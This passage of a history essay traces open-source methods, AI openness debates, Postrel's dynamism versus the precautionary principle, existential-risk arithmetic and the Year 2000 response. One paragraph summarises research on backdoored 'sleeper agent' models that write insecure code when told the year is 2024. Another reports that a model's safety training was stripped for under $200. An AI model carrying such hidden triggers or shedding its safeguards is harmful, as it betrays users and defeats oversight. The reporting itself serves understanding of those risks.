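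Raymond argued in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of the essay, that people looking for bugs do not have to coordinate with one another. Each needs to talk only to the person in charge, so a thousand reviewers need about a thousand connections. He summed up the benefit of having many reviewers as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Software engineers had good reason to expect the bazaar to fail, because if *n* programmers all have to coordinate with one another, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs need to talk, or 499,500 pairs for a thousand programmers.

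A simple calculation shows why this could work. Suppose each reviewer has a 1 per cent chance of noticing a particular bug. If they search independently, at least one of *n* reviewers will notice it with probability 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is about 95 per cent for 300 people. Variety matters as much as numbers, because 300 people with the same blind spot are no better than one. Raymond made the same point when he wrote that each new user tests a program in a slightly different way.

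Raymond's method depends on several conditions, most of which he stated himself. Volunteers can't begin from nothing, so somebody has to write a program that runs. The leader must recognise other people's good ideas and attract helpers without being able to give orders. The reviewers should be users who can program and who want the software to work. Mistakes must also do little harm. Raymond wrote that frequent releases leave developers with less to lose when "an occasional botch gets out the door", and Torvalds kept a stable version for people who did not want to risk new bugs.

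Raymond compared the Linux world to a free market or an ecology, and called the result a "spontaneous order" better than any central planner could have produced. Hayek's readers would have recognised the phrase. But the comparison leaves out Torvalds, who decided what went into the official version of Linux.

Later experience supports Raymond only in part. From 2012 to 2014 OpenSSL, a program that encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites, contained a bug called Heartbleed that let attackers read a server's memory. Anyone could have found it, but very few people were looking, and the project had only one full-time developer. The method worked better in 2024, when Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a computer took half a second longer than it should and traced the delay to a back door in XZ Utils, a volunteer project. Somebody had spent more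 than two years winning trust within the project to plant it. Freund raised the alarm before most systems had installed the bad version.

### Open nanotechnology and the open mind

People around Foresight wondered whether open-source methods would suit nanotechnology. Drexler had proposed a compromise in *Engines of Creation*: researchers would test molecular machines inside tiny sealed laboratories, which would let information out but destroy their contents if anyone broke in. In 2001 the sociologist Bryan Bruns suggested that nanotechnologists adopt the methods of Linux, hoping to make their research faster, more reliable and more widely available. Peterson, who testified to Congress about nanotechnology in 2003, applied the idea to defence. Slashdot's *Interviews* lists a talk she gave at a 2007 conference on the singularity, and the talk's title included the words "Open Source Physical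 Security".

Open designs make good sense for a sensor that detects poison, because the public can check that it works and does not spy on them. They make much less sense for a weapon or a machine that copies itself. Reviewers may find a dangerous flaw in a published design, but they cannot take the design back from somebody who wants to exploit the flaw.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) proposed using open source to build a superhuman mind, arguing that a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget. He planned an open-source AI architecture called Aicore and a programming language called Flare, which outside programmers would improve and companies would turn into an industry. He aimed for 2010, or preferably 2005, because he feared that a war fought with nanotechnology would otherwise come first, and so he saw anything that sped up the work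 as making the world safer.

Yudkowsky expected some governments to interfere. He proposed to oppose attempts to regulate AI, or to "evade those regulations if they are successful", and thought certain laws might force the project to move to Australia or China. If American patents or export rules blocked part of the software, anonymous programmers could write it overseas, and users' computers would download it automatically. Open source thus gave him a way around the law as well as free labour, much as it had done for the cypherpunks.

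Yudkowsky dropped the plan soon after he founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000. In a note added to the document, he explained that a private team might be able to build the AI with fewer resources than he had thought. A year later, a correspondent signing as Reason (2001) asked why the institute did not put its project on SourceForge, a website for shared code. Yudkowsky answered that reading Raymond had convinced him that open source suited only certain projects, not including general AI, although the institute might share some of its tools. When Reason suggested finishing the overall design and then dividing the work into pieces, Yudkowsky (2001) replied that coding a living mind would probably be more complicated than that.

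The institute grew more secretive as it took the dangers of AI more seriously. In November 2018 the institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought this was the wrong direction. In *Open Source AI* he argued that an open design would reassure the public that they, and experts they trusted, had a part in the decision. He was puzzled that the institute's leader wanted strict constraints on AI but expressed contempt for politics, and asked who would enforce the constraints if governments did not. Publishing the code would not enforce them either, since the public might read it and object without being able to stop anyone.

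### What nobody can take back

Nick Bostrom, by then a professor at Oxford, published a careful analysis of openness in AI in 2017. He distinguished between openness about a developer's science, code, data, safety methods, goals and capabilities. He expected sharing to do good in the short run, since useful software would reach more people at little cost, but he was more worried about the last stage before superintelligence.

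Bostrom's main concern was how far the most advanced developer would be ahead of its rivals. A developer with a year's lead could stop for six months to make its system safe. If everyone published everything, that lead might shrink to a few weeks, and stopping would then let a less careful rival overtake it. Bostrom also saw a danger in secrecy, which could let a small group keep the benefits of superintelligence for itself. He thought openness about safety methods and goals was much more clearly beneficial than openness about code.

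Because a single laboratory can make a dangerous method public, the risk of publication grows with the number of laboratories that discover it. Suppose that 20 laboratories discover the same method, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Raymond's argument about eyeballs relies on the same arithmetic, since each additional reviewer makes it more likely that at least one will find a bug.

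Defenders of openness reply that secrecy hides mistakes as well as dangers. The government designers of the Clipper chip missed a weakness that an outside researcher found, and a company selling a product has even less reason to look for flaws. Secrecy also leaves the most important decisions to a few executives. These are strong objections to letting companies check their own work, but weaker arguments for publishing everything, because drug companies already show regulators confidential data without publishing their formulas. An inspector with legal powers could review AI companies' confidential data in the same way. This would require a government agency, which many people in 1990s cyberculture would have ruled out.

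### OpenAI's promise

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, wanted to prevent one company from controlling advanced AI. They promised to encourage their researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world. Within weeks, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, was interpreting the "open" in the name more narrowly. He wrote in a January 2016 email that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed but that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI released the exchange eight years later during a dispute with Musk.

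OpenAI retreated from openness over several years. Its 2018 charter warned that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. In February 2019 the company held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it in November after seeing no strong evidence of harm. Customers could use the next model, GPT-3, only through OpenAI's service. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, the company withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Sutskever said that the early policy of openness had been wrong.

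It is hard to tell how much of OpenAI's secrecy was caution, since a company might keep the same information private to prevent misuse or to stay ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had also raised billions of dollars from Microsoft, and investors seldom fund something that everyone else can get for free. But Sutskever wrote his email before OpenAI had a commercial product to protect, which is some evidence that the worry about safety was real.

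### The dispute over open weights

After OpenAI stopped releasing open-weight language models, other companies took up the practice. An open-weight model is a trained model whose numbers, called weights, anyone can download, alter and pass on. Meta released several from 2023 onward, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which came close to OpenAI's best model at the time. Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, and in August 2025 the company released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

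Raymond's argument applies poorly to such models. A programmer can read source code and point to the faulty line, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed the difficulty in 2024 by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Open weights do help outside researchers, who can run thousands of tests and examine a model's internal activity without asking permission. But if they find a fault, the developer cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded.

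Users can also remove the protections. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues stripped the safety training from one of Meta's models for less than $200. How much harm this causes depends on what the model can do and on whether a criminal could get the same help elsewhere. In July 2024 a US Commerce Department agency found too little evidence of extra risk to justify restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor these models closely instead. That was a reasonable judgement about the models of 2024, but it may not hold for later ones. A government that waits for clear evidence that a model is harmful will get that evidence only after the model has been released.

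California's legislators faced the same difficulty that year. They wanted developers of the largest models to be able to shut those models down, but a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. The legislators limited the duty to copies the developer controlled, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

By 2026 Chinese companies were publishing the best open-weight models, and the American debate about openness had shifted to dependence on China. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba because it was good, fast and cheap. A business that builds its products around such a model may find it costly to replace later.

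A company that runs a Chinese model on its own computers does not have to send any data to China, so the main risks are hidden behaviour in the model and reliance on a foreign supplier for improvements. The American government could keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, or support American open models that compete with them. The restrictions would use the government's power as a customer, which works even though released models cannot be recalled. Supporting American models would reduce dependence on China but would not prevent misuse, since criminals could download those models too.

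## Virginia Postrel's case for open-ended progress and the precautionary principle

In 1998 Virginia Postrel, the editor of the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that society should try new things early and fix problems later, much as Eric Raymond had advised for software. Raymond's approach worked because a bug in Linux seldom did lasting harm. That January, a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners had agreed on a strong statement of the precautionary principle, the rule that serious possible harm justifies protective action before the science is settled. The Extropians sided with Postrel, and people who argue about AI regulation still use arguments from both sides.

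### Dynamists and stasists

In *The Future and Its Enemies*, Postrel argued that people's lives improve through many separate experiments rather than one plan. She started from Hayek's point that no planner can collect what everyone knows, and extended it from prices to skills and tastes. She cited the case of Vidal Sassoon, a British hairdresser who moved to New York in 1966. The state required him to take a test in finger waving and reverse pincurling, techniques his haircuts had made obsolete. He refused, and eventually forced the officials to promise a new test. Postrel did not think more common sense would have helped, because the officials sincerely believed his haircuts went against common sense.

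Most experiments fail, so progress by trial and error also needs people who are free to criticise, compete and refuse to buy. Kleenex, for example, once sold tissues under the name Avert Virucidal, which frightened customers away.

Postrel thought attitudes to this process divided people more deeply than left and right did. Dynamists trust open-ended trial and error, while stasists want to halt change or control it. Doucet's *Dynamists vs. Stasists* quotes her division of the stasists into "reactionaries, whose central value is stability, and technocrats, whose central value is control". Reactionaries want to keep or restore an older way of life, as many neo-Luddites did, while technocrats may like progress but want experts to direct it. The two often work together. A contemporary review, the Washington Examiner's *Forward to the Future*, mentions followers of the conservative Pat Buchanan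 and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who both opposed free trade.

Postrel's division explains some odd alliances, but it is too coarse for questions of safety. It counts officials who examine hairdressers and those who inspect nuclear reactors alike as technocrats, although a reactor accident can do far more lasting harm than a bad haircut. It also has no obvious place for someone who wants complete freedom for a thousand technologies and a licence for one.

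### Five conditions for good rules

Postrel did not reject all law. In Reason's *The Bonds of Life*, she called it nonsensical to accuse opponents of restrictive laws of wanting a society without rules, and gave five conditions that good rules meet:

1. They let people, alone or in groups, act on their own knowledge.
2. They apply to simple, general units that people can combine in many ways. A shipping container can hold chainsaws or Barbie dolls, and the port handles both in the same way.
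3. They allow people to make lasting promises that others can understand, believe and enforce.
4. They protect criticism, competition and feedback.
5. They provide a framework in which people can set up more specific rules of their own, which compete with one another.

Her evidence for the first condition included Habitat, an online world that Chip Morningstar and his colleagues built in 1985. The programmers wrote and could change every rule, yet the players kept surprising them. A few players noticed that one machine sold dolls for 75 tokens and another, in a different region, bought them for 100. They repeated the trade until they could afford crystal balls, which cost 18,000 tokens and could be sold to a third machine for 30,000. The money supply grew fivefold overnight.

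The third condition gives the state a large role. The economist Hernando de Soto had found that opening a small garment factory legally in Peru took 289 days, 11 permits and $1,231. Postrel cited these figures to criticize bad regulation, but she also stressed de Soto's finding that Peruvians who worked outside the law suffered from the lack of good law. They could not enforce a partnership agreement, and without a secure title they could not mortgage a house.

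To illustrate the fifth condition, she described the fishermen of Alanya, Turkey, who were fighting over the best fishing spots in the 1970s. After more than a decade of experiments, their cooperative gave each boat two turns a year at every site. Anybody who took a good spot out of turn would meet the boat that was entitled to it. National law allowed such arrangements but did not require them.

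Postrel added to the fourth condition that nobody should be able to conduct experiments "insulated from the effects of failure". She was thinking of firms that governments protect from competition, but the condition also applies to other companies. A company can lose no more than it owns, so if its experiment could do a thousand times as much damage as the company is worth, it is insulated from nearly all the effects of failure. Its insurers and shareholders have little reason to care about damage beyond what they could lose. Her rules therefore give a reason to regulate very dangerous experiments, though she did not draw that conclusion.

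### The Wingspread Statement

The campaigners met from 23 to 25 January 1998 at the Wingspread conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin. According to IATP's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they agreed that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even if some causes and effects are "not fully established scientifically". They put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, not on the public. They also wanted an open and democratic process that examined every alternative, including doing nothing.

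The Wingspread statement is a strong form of the principle. It creates a duty to act, does not require the harm to be serious, and leaves out any condition about cost. Governments had adopted a weaker form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

The organisers' copy of the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*, from SEHN, opens with the harms that worried the signers, including learning difficulties, asthma, cancer, birth defects, extinct species, climate change and damage to the ozone layer. The list shows that existing rules had not prevented every harm, but not that precaution would have. Scientists still dispute how much pollution contributes to some of the diseases.

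Defenders of the precautionary principle have better evidence in particular cases. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a collection of such cases, *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. A British factory inspector reported the harmful effects of asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999. A Dutch study cited in the collection estimated that banning asbestos in 1965, when its link with one cancer was plausible but unproven, instead of in 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims. Governments did act early with the Montreal Protocol, which they agreed before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole.

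### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein, a law professor then at Chicago, made the best-known objection to the strong form of the principle in a 2003 article and in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that if any possible harm is enough to forbid a course of action, the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Banning nuclear power may mean burning more coal, which kills people through air pollution and warms the climate. Strict testing keeps dangerous drugs off the market, but it also delays useful drugs, and some patients die waiting for them.

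Sunstein thought people do not notice this because they look at only some of the risks. They fear new and man-made dangers more than familiar or natural ones, and they mind a loss more than missing out on a gain. The Technium, Kevin Kelly's blog, makes a similar argument that the downsides of inaction should be counted, since some of them become visible only after a long time.

Defenders reply that Sunstein attacked a version nobody applies. The Wingspread signers had asked for all the alternatives to be examined, so they did not assume that doing nothing was safe. The Swedish philosopher Per Sandin and his colleagues had argued in 2002 that decision-makers should act only on threats with some scientific support, and should apply the principle to their precautions as well. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed to limit the principle to cases where nobody can give reliable probabilities,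 the worst outcome of the risky choice is unacceptable, and people care little about gains beyond what the safe choice already offers.

These repairs work, but the resulting principle is closer to the Rio version than to the Wingspread one. Sunstein accepted special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, so the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Gardiner's last condition also explains why the Extropians were so hostile to precaution. They hoped new technology would save them from ageing and death, so they cared a great deal about the gains and believed they would die if society made the safe choice.

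### The Extropians' counter-offensive

More (1998) had already reached conclusions much like Postrel's in *The Extropian Principles*. He replaced his earlier principle of "spontaneous order" with "open society" and wrote that no group of experts could understand and control an economy made up of people like themselves. He was less reckless than his critics sometimes assumed, and described the Extropians as "radical in intent but cautious in approach" because changes to complex systems have unintended consequences.

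His group's conferences became more combative over the years. Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* records that the organisers of the 1997 meeting warned of a "growing wave of Luddites", although Eric Drexler's keynote was about how to be cautious and conservative. By June 2001 they were planning a "cultural counter-offensive" against opponents ranging from Prince Charles to Bill Joy. One panel discussed how to overcome resistance from "bioconservatives and technophobes", and the programme listed one of its members as "Luddite Tracker". Despite this contempt for people who worried about other technologies, some participants took worries about AI seriously, and another panel, which included Eliezer Yudkowsky, discussed how to make a superintelligence friendly.

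In February 2004 the institute held a two-week online meeting, the Vital Progress Summit, to answer a report by President George W. Bush's bioethics council. The keynote contributors included Ray Kurzweil, Christine Peterson and Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of Postrel's old magazine. They considered the precautionary principle their opponents' most useful weapon, and More wrote a replacement for it.

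Some Extropians supported certain regulations or government funding for basic research, according to Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ*. The FAQ also lists a question about the dangers of biotechnology, nanotechnology and machine intelligence, but the answer is blank, as are several others.

### More's Proactionary Principle

More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, made seven demands:

1. Whoever proposes a restriction has to justify it, because the freedom to innovate is valuable.
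2. People should judge risks by the available science, not by popular opinion, and allow for common errors of reasoning.
3. Known threats to health and the environment come before hypothetical ones.
4. Technological risks count the same as natural risks, and the benefits of technology count in full.
5. The calculation includes what people lose by giving up a technology, and the risks of whatever they use instead.
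6. Restrictions are worth considering only if the harm is both probable enough and severe enough to matter. They should allow for people's ability to adapt and stay in proportion to the likely harm.
7. In choosing between restrictions, threats to human and other intelligent life come first. Immediate threats come before distant ones, more certain before less certain, and irreversible before temporary.

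The fourth and fifth demands answer Sunstein's objection, and any sensible regulator should accept them. The first demand reverses the Wingspread rule. A burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence, because then whoever bears it loses. The Wingspread signers would stop an untested technology and More would let it go ahead, both without learning whether it is safe.

More was unfair to his opponents in places. He misdated the Wingspread Statement to 1999 and dropped the word "fully" from its best-known sentence, which makes the signers appear to act on links nobody has established. He also described a version of the precautionary principle that bars any technology without scientific proof that it will do no harm, but he named nobody who held it. He claimed that widespread precaution would have prevented X-rays, yet several early X-ray workers died of radiation injuries, and shielding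 them would have cost little.

More later softened the principle. Version 1.2, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), includes responsibilities for people who develop new technologies as well as for people who restrict them. When More (2005) posted a nearly final text to the Extropians' list that November, he said it was now the centre of a book he had half written.

Disagreement between the two principles is often about who bears the harm. Holbrook and Briggle (2013) point out in *Knowing and acting* that companies benefit from acting early but do not bear the full burden of any pollution that follows. People whose water is at risk would rather anticipate the problem than fix it afterwards. Max More thought common-law liability would protect them, because it makes companies pay for the injuries they cause. This protection depends on the victims surviving to sue and the company having enough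 money to pay.

### When an error is the last one

Suppose each trial of a technology has a 1 per cent chance of ruining the experimenter, and the trials are independent. The chance of surviving *n* trials is then 0.99^*n*, which falls below one half at the 69th trial and is about 37 per cent after 100.

The effect of a 1 per cent risk of ruin depends on who is ruined. If a hundred firms each run one trial and each can ruin only itself, about one will fail and the other 99 can learn from it. The process Postrel describes is of this kind, and it works well. If any failure ruins everybody, the same hundred trials carry a 63 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves no one to learn from it. People would also have little warning, because anyone still alive after 50 trials will have seen 50 successes. To have a 90 per cent chance of surviving all hundred trials, they would have to reduce the risk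 of each to about 0.1 per cent without ever having seen a failure.

Nick Bostrom made this argument to other transhumanists in a March 2002 paper on existential risks. He defined these as risks that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential, and gave badly programmed superintelligence as one example. Trial and error cannot work against them, he wrote, because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". He added that protection from such risks is a global public good, which markets will undersupply because everybody benefits whether or not they pay. This directly challenged the expectation that good outcomes would emerge from separate decisions.

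More's principle works badly for Bostrom's cases. A disaster that would end humanity has by definition never happened, so it will always be hypothetical, and it will usually be distant and uncertain. Those criteria give it the lowest priority, even though the principle also puts threats to intelligent life and irreversible harm first. More did not say how to weigh the criteria against one another.

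Dynamists have three answers. More's own was that stagnation is dangerous too, since it leaves people exposed to disease and natural disasters. This is right in principle. If a trial had a 1 per cent chance of ruin but permanently removed a natural danger of 0.1 per cent a year, it would prevent as much risk as it created in about ten years. But natural dangers to the whole species are much smaller than that. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the length of time humans have existed to estimate that the natural risk of extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. At that rate, even a trial that removed every natural threat would take about 140 years to offset its own risk. The danger of stagnation is therefore a poor argument for risking everyone's lives, though stagnation would still lead to many deaths.

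The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky developed the second answer in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people learn which dangers are real by making small mistakes. A rule that forbids any trial not guaranteed to be safe also prevents the learning that would make later trials safer. Bostrom's argument concerns only the last error, and there may be many smaller ones before it. This is a good reason to test weaker machines thoroughly, but the tests help only if stronger machines fail in similar ways.

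The third answer is that a central authority can also make a mistake nobody can undo. Bostrom gave critics an example in a 2019 paper, where he imagined that inventors might one day produce a "black ball", a technology that destroys civilisation by default. He argued that guarding against this in general would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world. A government with that power could keep it permanently. In 2002 he had mainly proposed the much milder policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, because he doubted that anybody could stop a technology with large commercial potential.

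### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, the Netscape co-founder and prominent Silicon Valley investor, revived the older quarrel on 16 October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), in which he called the precautionary principle "deeply immoral" and an enemy. He saw a sixty-year campaign against technology and listed "existential risk" first among its labels. His "patron saints" include Postrel, Hayek, Kurzweil, Stewart Brand, Kevin Kelly and Louis Rossetto, a list that covers much of the milieu that read Wired in 1995. In a response titled *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, the economics writer Noah Smith welcomed the manifesto's "extropian enthusiasm".

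Andreessen said that opponents of nuclear power invented the precautionary principle. Max More had traced it, more accurately, to the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which officials developed in the 1970s largely to deal with air pollution.

Andreessen's main claim about AI is that any slowdown will lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". To test this on his own terms, suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. About 60 million people die each year, so a year's delay would mean about 60 million deaths. Extinction would kill more than 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by about three-quarters of a percentage point. Andreessen could reply that the danger is smaller than that or that delay would not reduce it, but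 these are claims about probabilities, and calling delay murder does not help settle them.

Postrel shared the manifesto with her readers but kept some distance from it, calling manifestos "more vigorous than rigorous" in *The Future Two Perspectives*. She had considered objecting to another of its patron saints, the Italian Futurist Filippo Marinetti, who had called for war and the destruction of museums. She disliked the wish to destroy what earlier generations had made, because dynamists, as she understood them, build on that work.

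### The argument over AI rules in 2025 and 2026

*We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (Toner, 2025) uses Postrel's book to criticise both camps. Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. She thinks people who worry about AI are wrongly called enemies of technology, since most of those she knows love it. But she finds some of their ideas stasist, including the 2023 push to license the training of the largest models and the assumption that fewer leading projects would be safer. Bostrom's paper on black balls is probably her least favourite in the field.

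Toner then argues that a world in which AI makes the decisions and people are dead or powerless would lack the dynamism Postrel values, however inventive its machines were. Preventing that outcome is therefore part of defending an open future, as long as nobody does it by concentrating power. She recommends transparency, protection for whistleblowers and independent audits, all of which fit Postrel's five conditions. She also generally favours open models, with some extra caution before the most advanced are released. She admits she has no complete solution. If a true black ball exists, she thinks humanity is probably lost anyway, but she expects many dangers to be shades of grey that depend on how society handles them.

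The most useful application of Postrel's ideas to AI separates the question of what kind of rules to have from the question of whether to have rules at all. It is weakest against a "black ball", Nick Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Audits and transparency can reveal such a danger, but someone still needs the authority to stop the experiment when an auditor finds one.

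Other writers use the same ideas to argue for waiting to regulate. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, say that good policy comes from experience and that regulating new tools such as AI companions too early cuts the learning short. Dickinson's law-journal article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more strongly that "however fast technology may move, the law must not chase it". The Daily Economy's *Regulating AI Violates the Bourgeois Bargain* appeals directly to dynamism and stasism, and favours responding to actual problems over preventing theoretical ones. Waiting is reasonable for most uses of AI, such as shopping assistants, because lawmakers can correct their mistakes later, but this approach gives no guidance about harms such as human extinction, after which nobody could correct the law.

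Postrel remains suspicious of well-meant rules. In August 2026 she told the writer Brink Lindsey that societies tend to pile up rules meant to make life fairer, which "end up stifling people's ability to pursue their ambitions" (Lindsey, 2026, *Everyday ambition, everyday abundance, with Virginia Postrel*). In the same conversation, she complained that people discuss technology as if computers and AI were the only kind.

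Andreessen has compared resistance to AI with the British "red flag" laws, which required a man with a flag to walk in front of a motor vehicle. The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2026), points out in *The red flag (not that one)* that Parliament passed the laws for steam traction engines, which frightened horses, and dropped the flag in 1878, before Karl Benz built his first petrol car. Britain's abolition of speed limits for cars in 1931 is a more instructive case. By 1934 cars were killing more than 7,000 people a year, about 70 per cent of them pedestrians and cyclists, when barely a tenth of households owned a car. Parliament introduced a limit of 30 miles an hour in towns in 1935, and deaths fell by more than 10 per cent in the first year, though compulsory driving tests also began that year.

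Quiggin's history supports regulation, but it also supports Postrel's belief in trial and error, because Parliament tried having no limit, saw the results and changed its mind. It could do so because the country survived the deaths, terrible as they were, and was able to count them.

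## The Year 2000 bug and the charge that the singularity is a religion

Much of the damage from the Year 2000 bug was due everywhere on one night, so governments could not wait to see the harm first, as Parliament could when it counted the road deaths of 1934 before bringing back a speed limit. Governments acted in advance and on a large scale, while Wired was still urging them to leave computers alone. The approaching date also made it easy to compare people who expected a singularity with Christians who expected the end of the world.

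### A subtraction that goes wrong

Computer memory was so expensive in the 1950s and 1960s that programmers stored years as two digits, writing 65 for 1965. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), the programmers expected owners to replace the programs before 2000. Many owners did not replace them.

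Suppose a pension office's program calculates a person's age by subtracting the last two digits of the birth year from those of the current year. In 1999, it correctly calculates the age of someone born in 1935 as 99 − 35 = 64. A year later, it calculates 00 − 35 = −35. If the program drops the minus sign, it treats the 65-year-old as 35 and refuses the pension.

A programmer could widen every date to four digits, or add a rule that reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. The rule was cheaper, but it fails in 2030, and two programs with different cut-off years will place some dates in different centuries. The hard part of either repair was finding every date in millions of lines of often undocumented code.

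Anyone could check the forecast of Year 2000 failures by setting a spare computer's clock forward, and some failures happened before 2000. In 1997 a Michigan greengrocer sued the supplier of its cash registers, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000.

### What it cost and what broke

Many organisations budgeted a dollar for each line of code. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the committee's final report, cited a Commerce Department estimate that American government and business had spent about $100 billion. It also cited two worldwide estimates, $320 billion from a research firm and $500 billion from a Newsweek journalist.

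Serious people were unsure what would happen. Robert Bennett, the Utah Republican who chaired the committee, said in June 1998 that he did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. Edward Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank, put the chance of a recession at 70 per cent. Gary North, a Christian writer with a popular website, expected banks and power grids to fail and civilisation to collapse. In August 1998 Wired ran an article headlined "The Y2K Solution: Run for Your Life!!" about programmers who were preparing to flee.

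The committee's 1999 report called talk of the death of civilisation "greatly exaggerated" but the Year 2000 problem "very real", as quoted in Baptist Press' *Y2K ‘very real,’ more effort needed to avert disruptions*. Late that year, President Clinton said he expected "no major national breakdowns", according to CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns*.

Clinton was right. The committee heard of hundreds of faults, including late Medicare payments, double billing by credit card companies, trouble with emergency telephone lines, a degraded spy satellite system and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange. Technicians fixed most of them quickly. Perhaps the worst case came to light after the committee had closed. Until late May 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's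 syndrome. Two women had abortions as a result, and four others had babies with the condition after the hospital told them their risk was low.

### How governments responded

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York commissioned a study of the bug in 1996 and urged Clinton to put someone in charge of dealing with the problem. Bennett asked for a Year 2000 "czar" in November 1997. According to the committee's 1999 report, Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion by executive order three months later. Its chairman, John Koskinen, set up more than 20 working groups, in which federal agencies met with trade associations from the industries they knew best. Telephone companies, banks and power companies began publishing assessments of one another's readiness, since each depended on the others.

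Bennett's committee, which the Senate created in April 1998, held 35 hearings and wrote hundreds of letters, partly to move responsibility from technicians to chief executives. Companies had been reluctant to discuss their faults, because customers might sue over a wrong statement and because sharing information with competitors might break competition law. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 reduced both risks, partly by limiting companies' liability for statements they made in good faith.

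About 120 countries sent delegates to a United Nations meeting on the bug in December 1998. Koskinen thought "probably half" of them did not know why they were there. When the UN met again six months later, more than 170 countries came, and nearly all had begun serious national programmes. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which worked under UN auspices with World Bank money, passed repair methods from the countries that had started early to those that had not.

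Very little of this was regulation. The committee thought there was too little time for new rules, except in industries such as finance that already had regulators. The Securities and Exchange Commission took action against brokers who failed to report on their readiness. A reader of Hayek could therefore count the episode as a success for voluntary cooperation, though the companies cooperated after Congress had changed the law and while senators were asking them difficult questions. The new bodies also closed when the work was done, which many libertarians would not have expected. Bennett's committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, and Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000) reports that the President's council did the same about a month later.

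The Year 2000 bug had a fixed date and a mechanism that anyone could demonstrate, and its potential victims knew they owned affected computers. By contrast, Vinge's range of dates for superhuman AI spanned 25 years, experts in 1999 disagreed about whether it was possible, and the harm would fall on everyone, so no industry had a special reason to raise it with Congress. These differences probably explain Washington's lack of an AI policy better than libertarian ideas do.

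### Success or exaggeration

Koskinen argued in *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that the lack of major failures at the date change showed that the repairs had worked. But there would also have been no major failures if the bug had never been very dangerous, so we cannot tell whether the repairs worked without a comparison.

Sceptics pointed out that Italy, Spain and Russia had spent less per person than the United States and also had few problems. The economist John Quiggin made the fullest version of this argument in 2005. He added that many small businesses had done nothing beforehand, planning to fix computers if they failed, and had no serious trouble.

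The low level of disruption abroad also surprised the committee, which offered several explanations. Some countries relied less on computers than it had assumed, and those that started late could use American tools and experience. Multinational companies had repaired their foreign offices, and many organisations had turned their clocks back or switched to manual work for a few days. Governments also concealed problems. The committee noted that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found many there. Bennett told the Senate that some people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

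These explanations weaken the sceptics' comparison, but some also support their conclusion. Starting late was good enough for a country that could begin in November 1999 or go back to paper for a weekend. The clearest exaggeration concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as pumps and medical devices. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 per cent of them would fail. Tests at the end of 1999 put the figure at 0.001 per cent, so the projection was at least 2,000 times too high.

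Programmers at banks and pension offices could produce the Year 2000 failures on demand, so the repairs there were necessary. Other organisations probably wasted much of the money they spent on chips and less important machines, though some of it bought modern equipment they would have needed soon anyway.

### Where "the rapture of the nerds" came from

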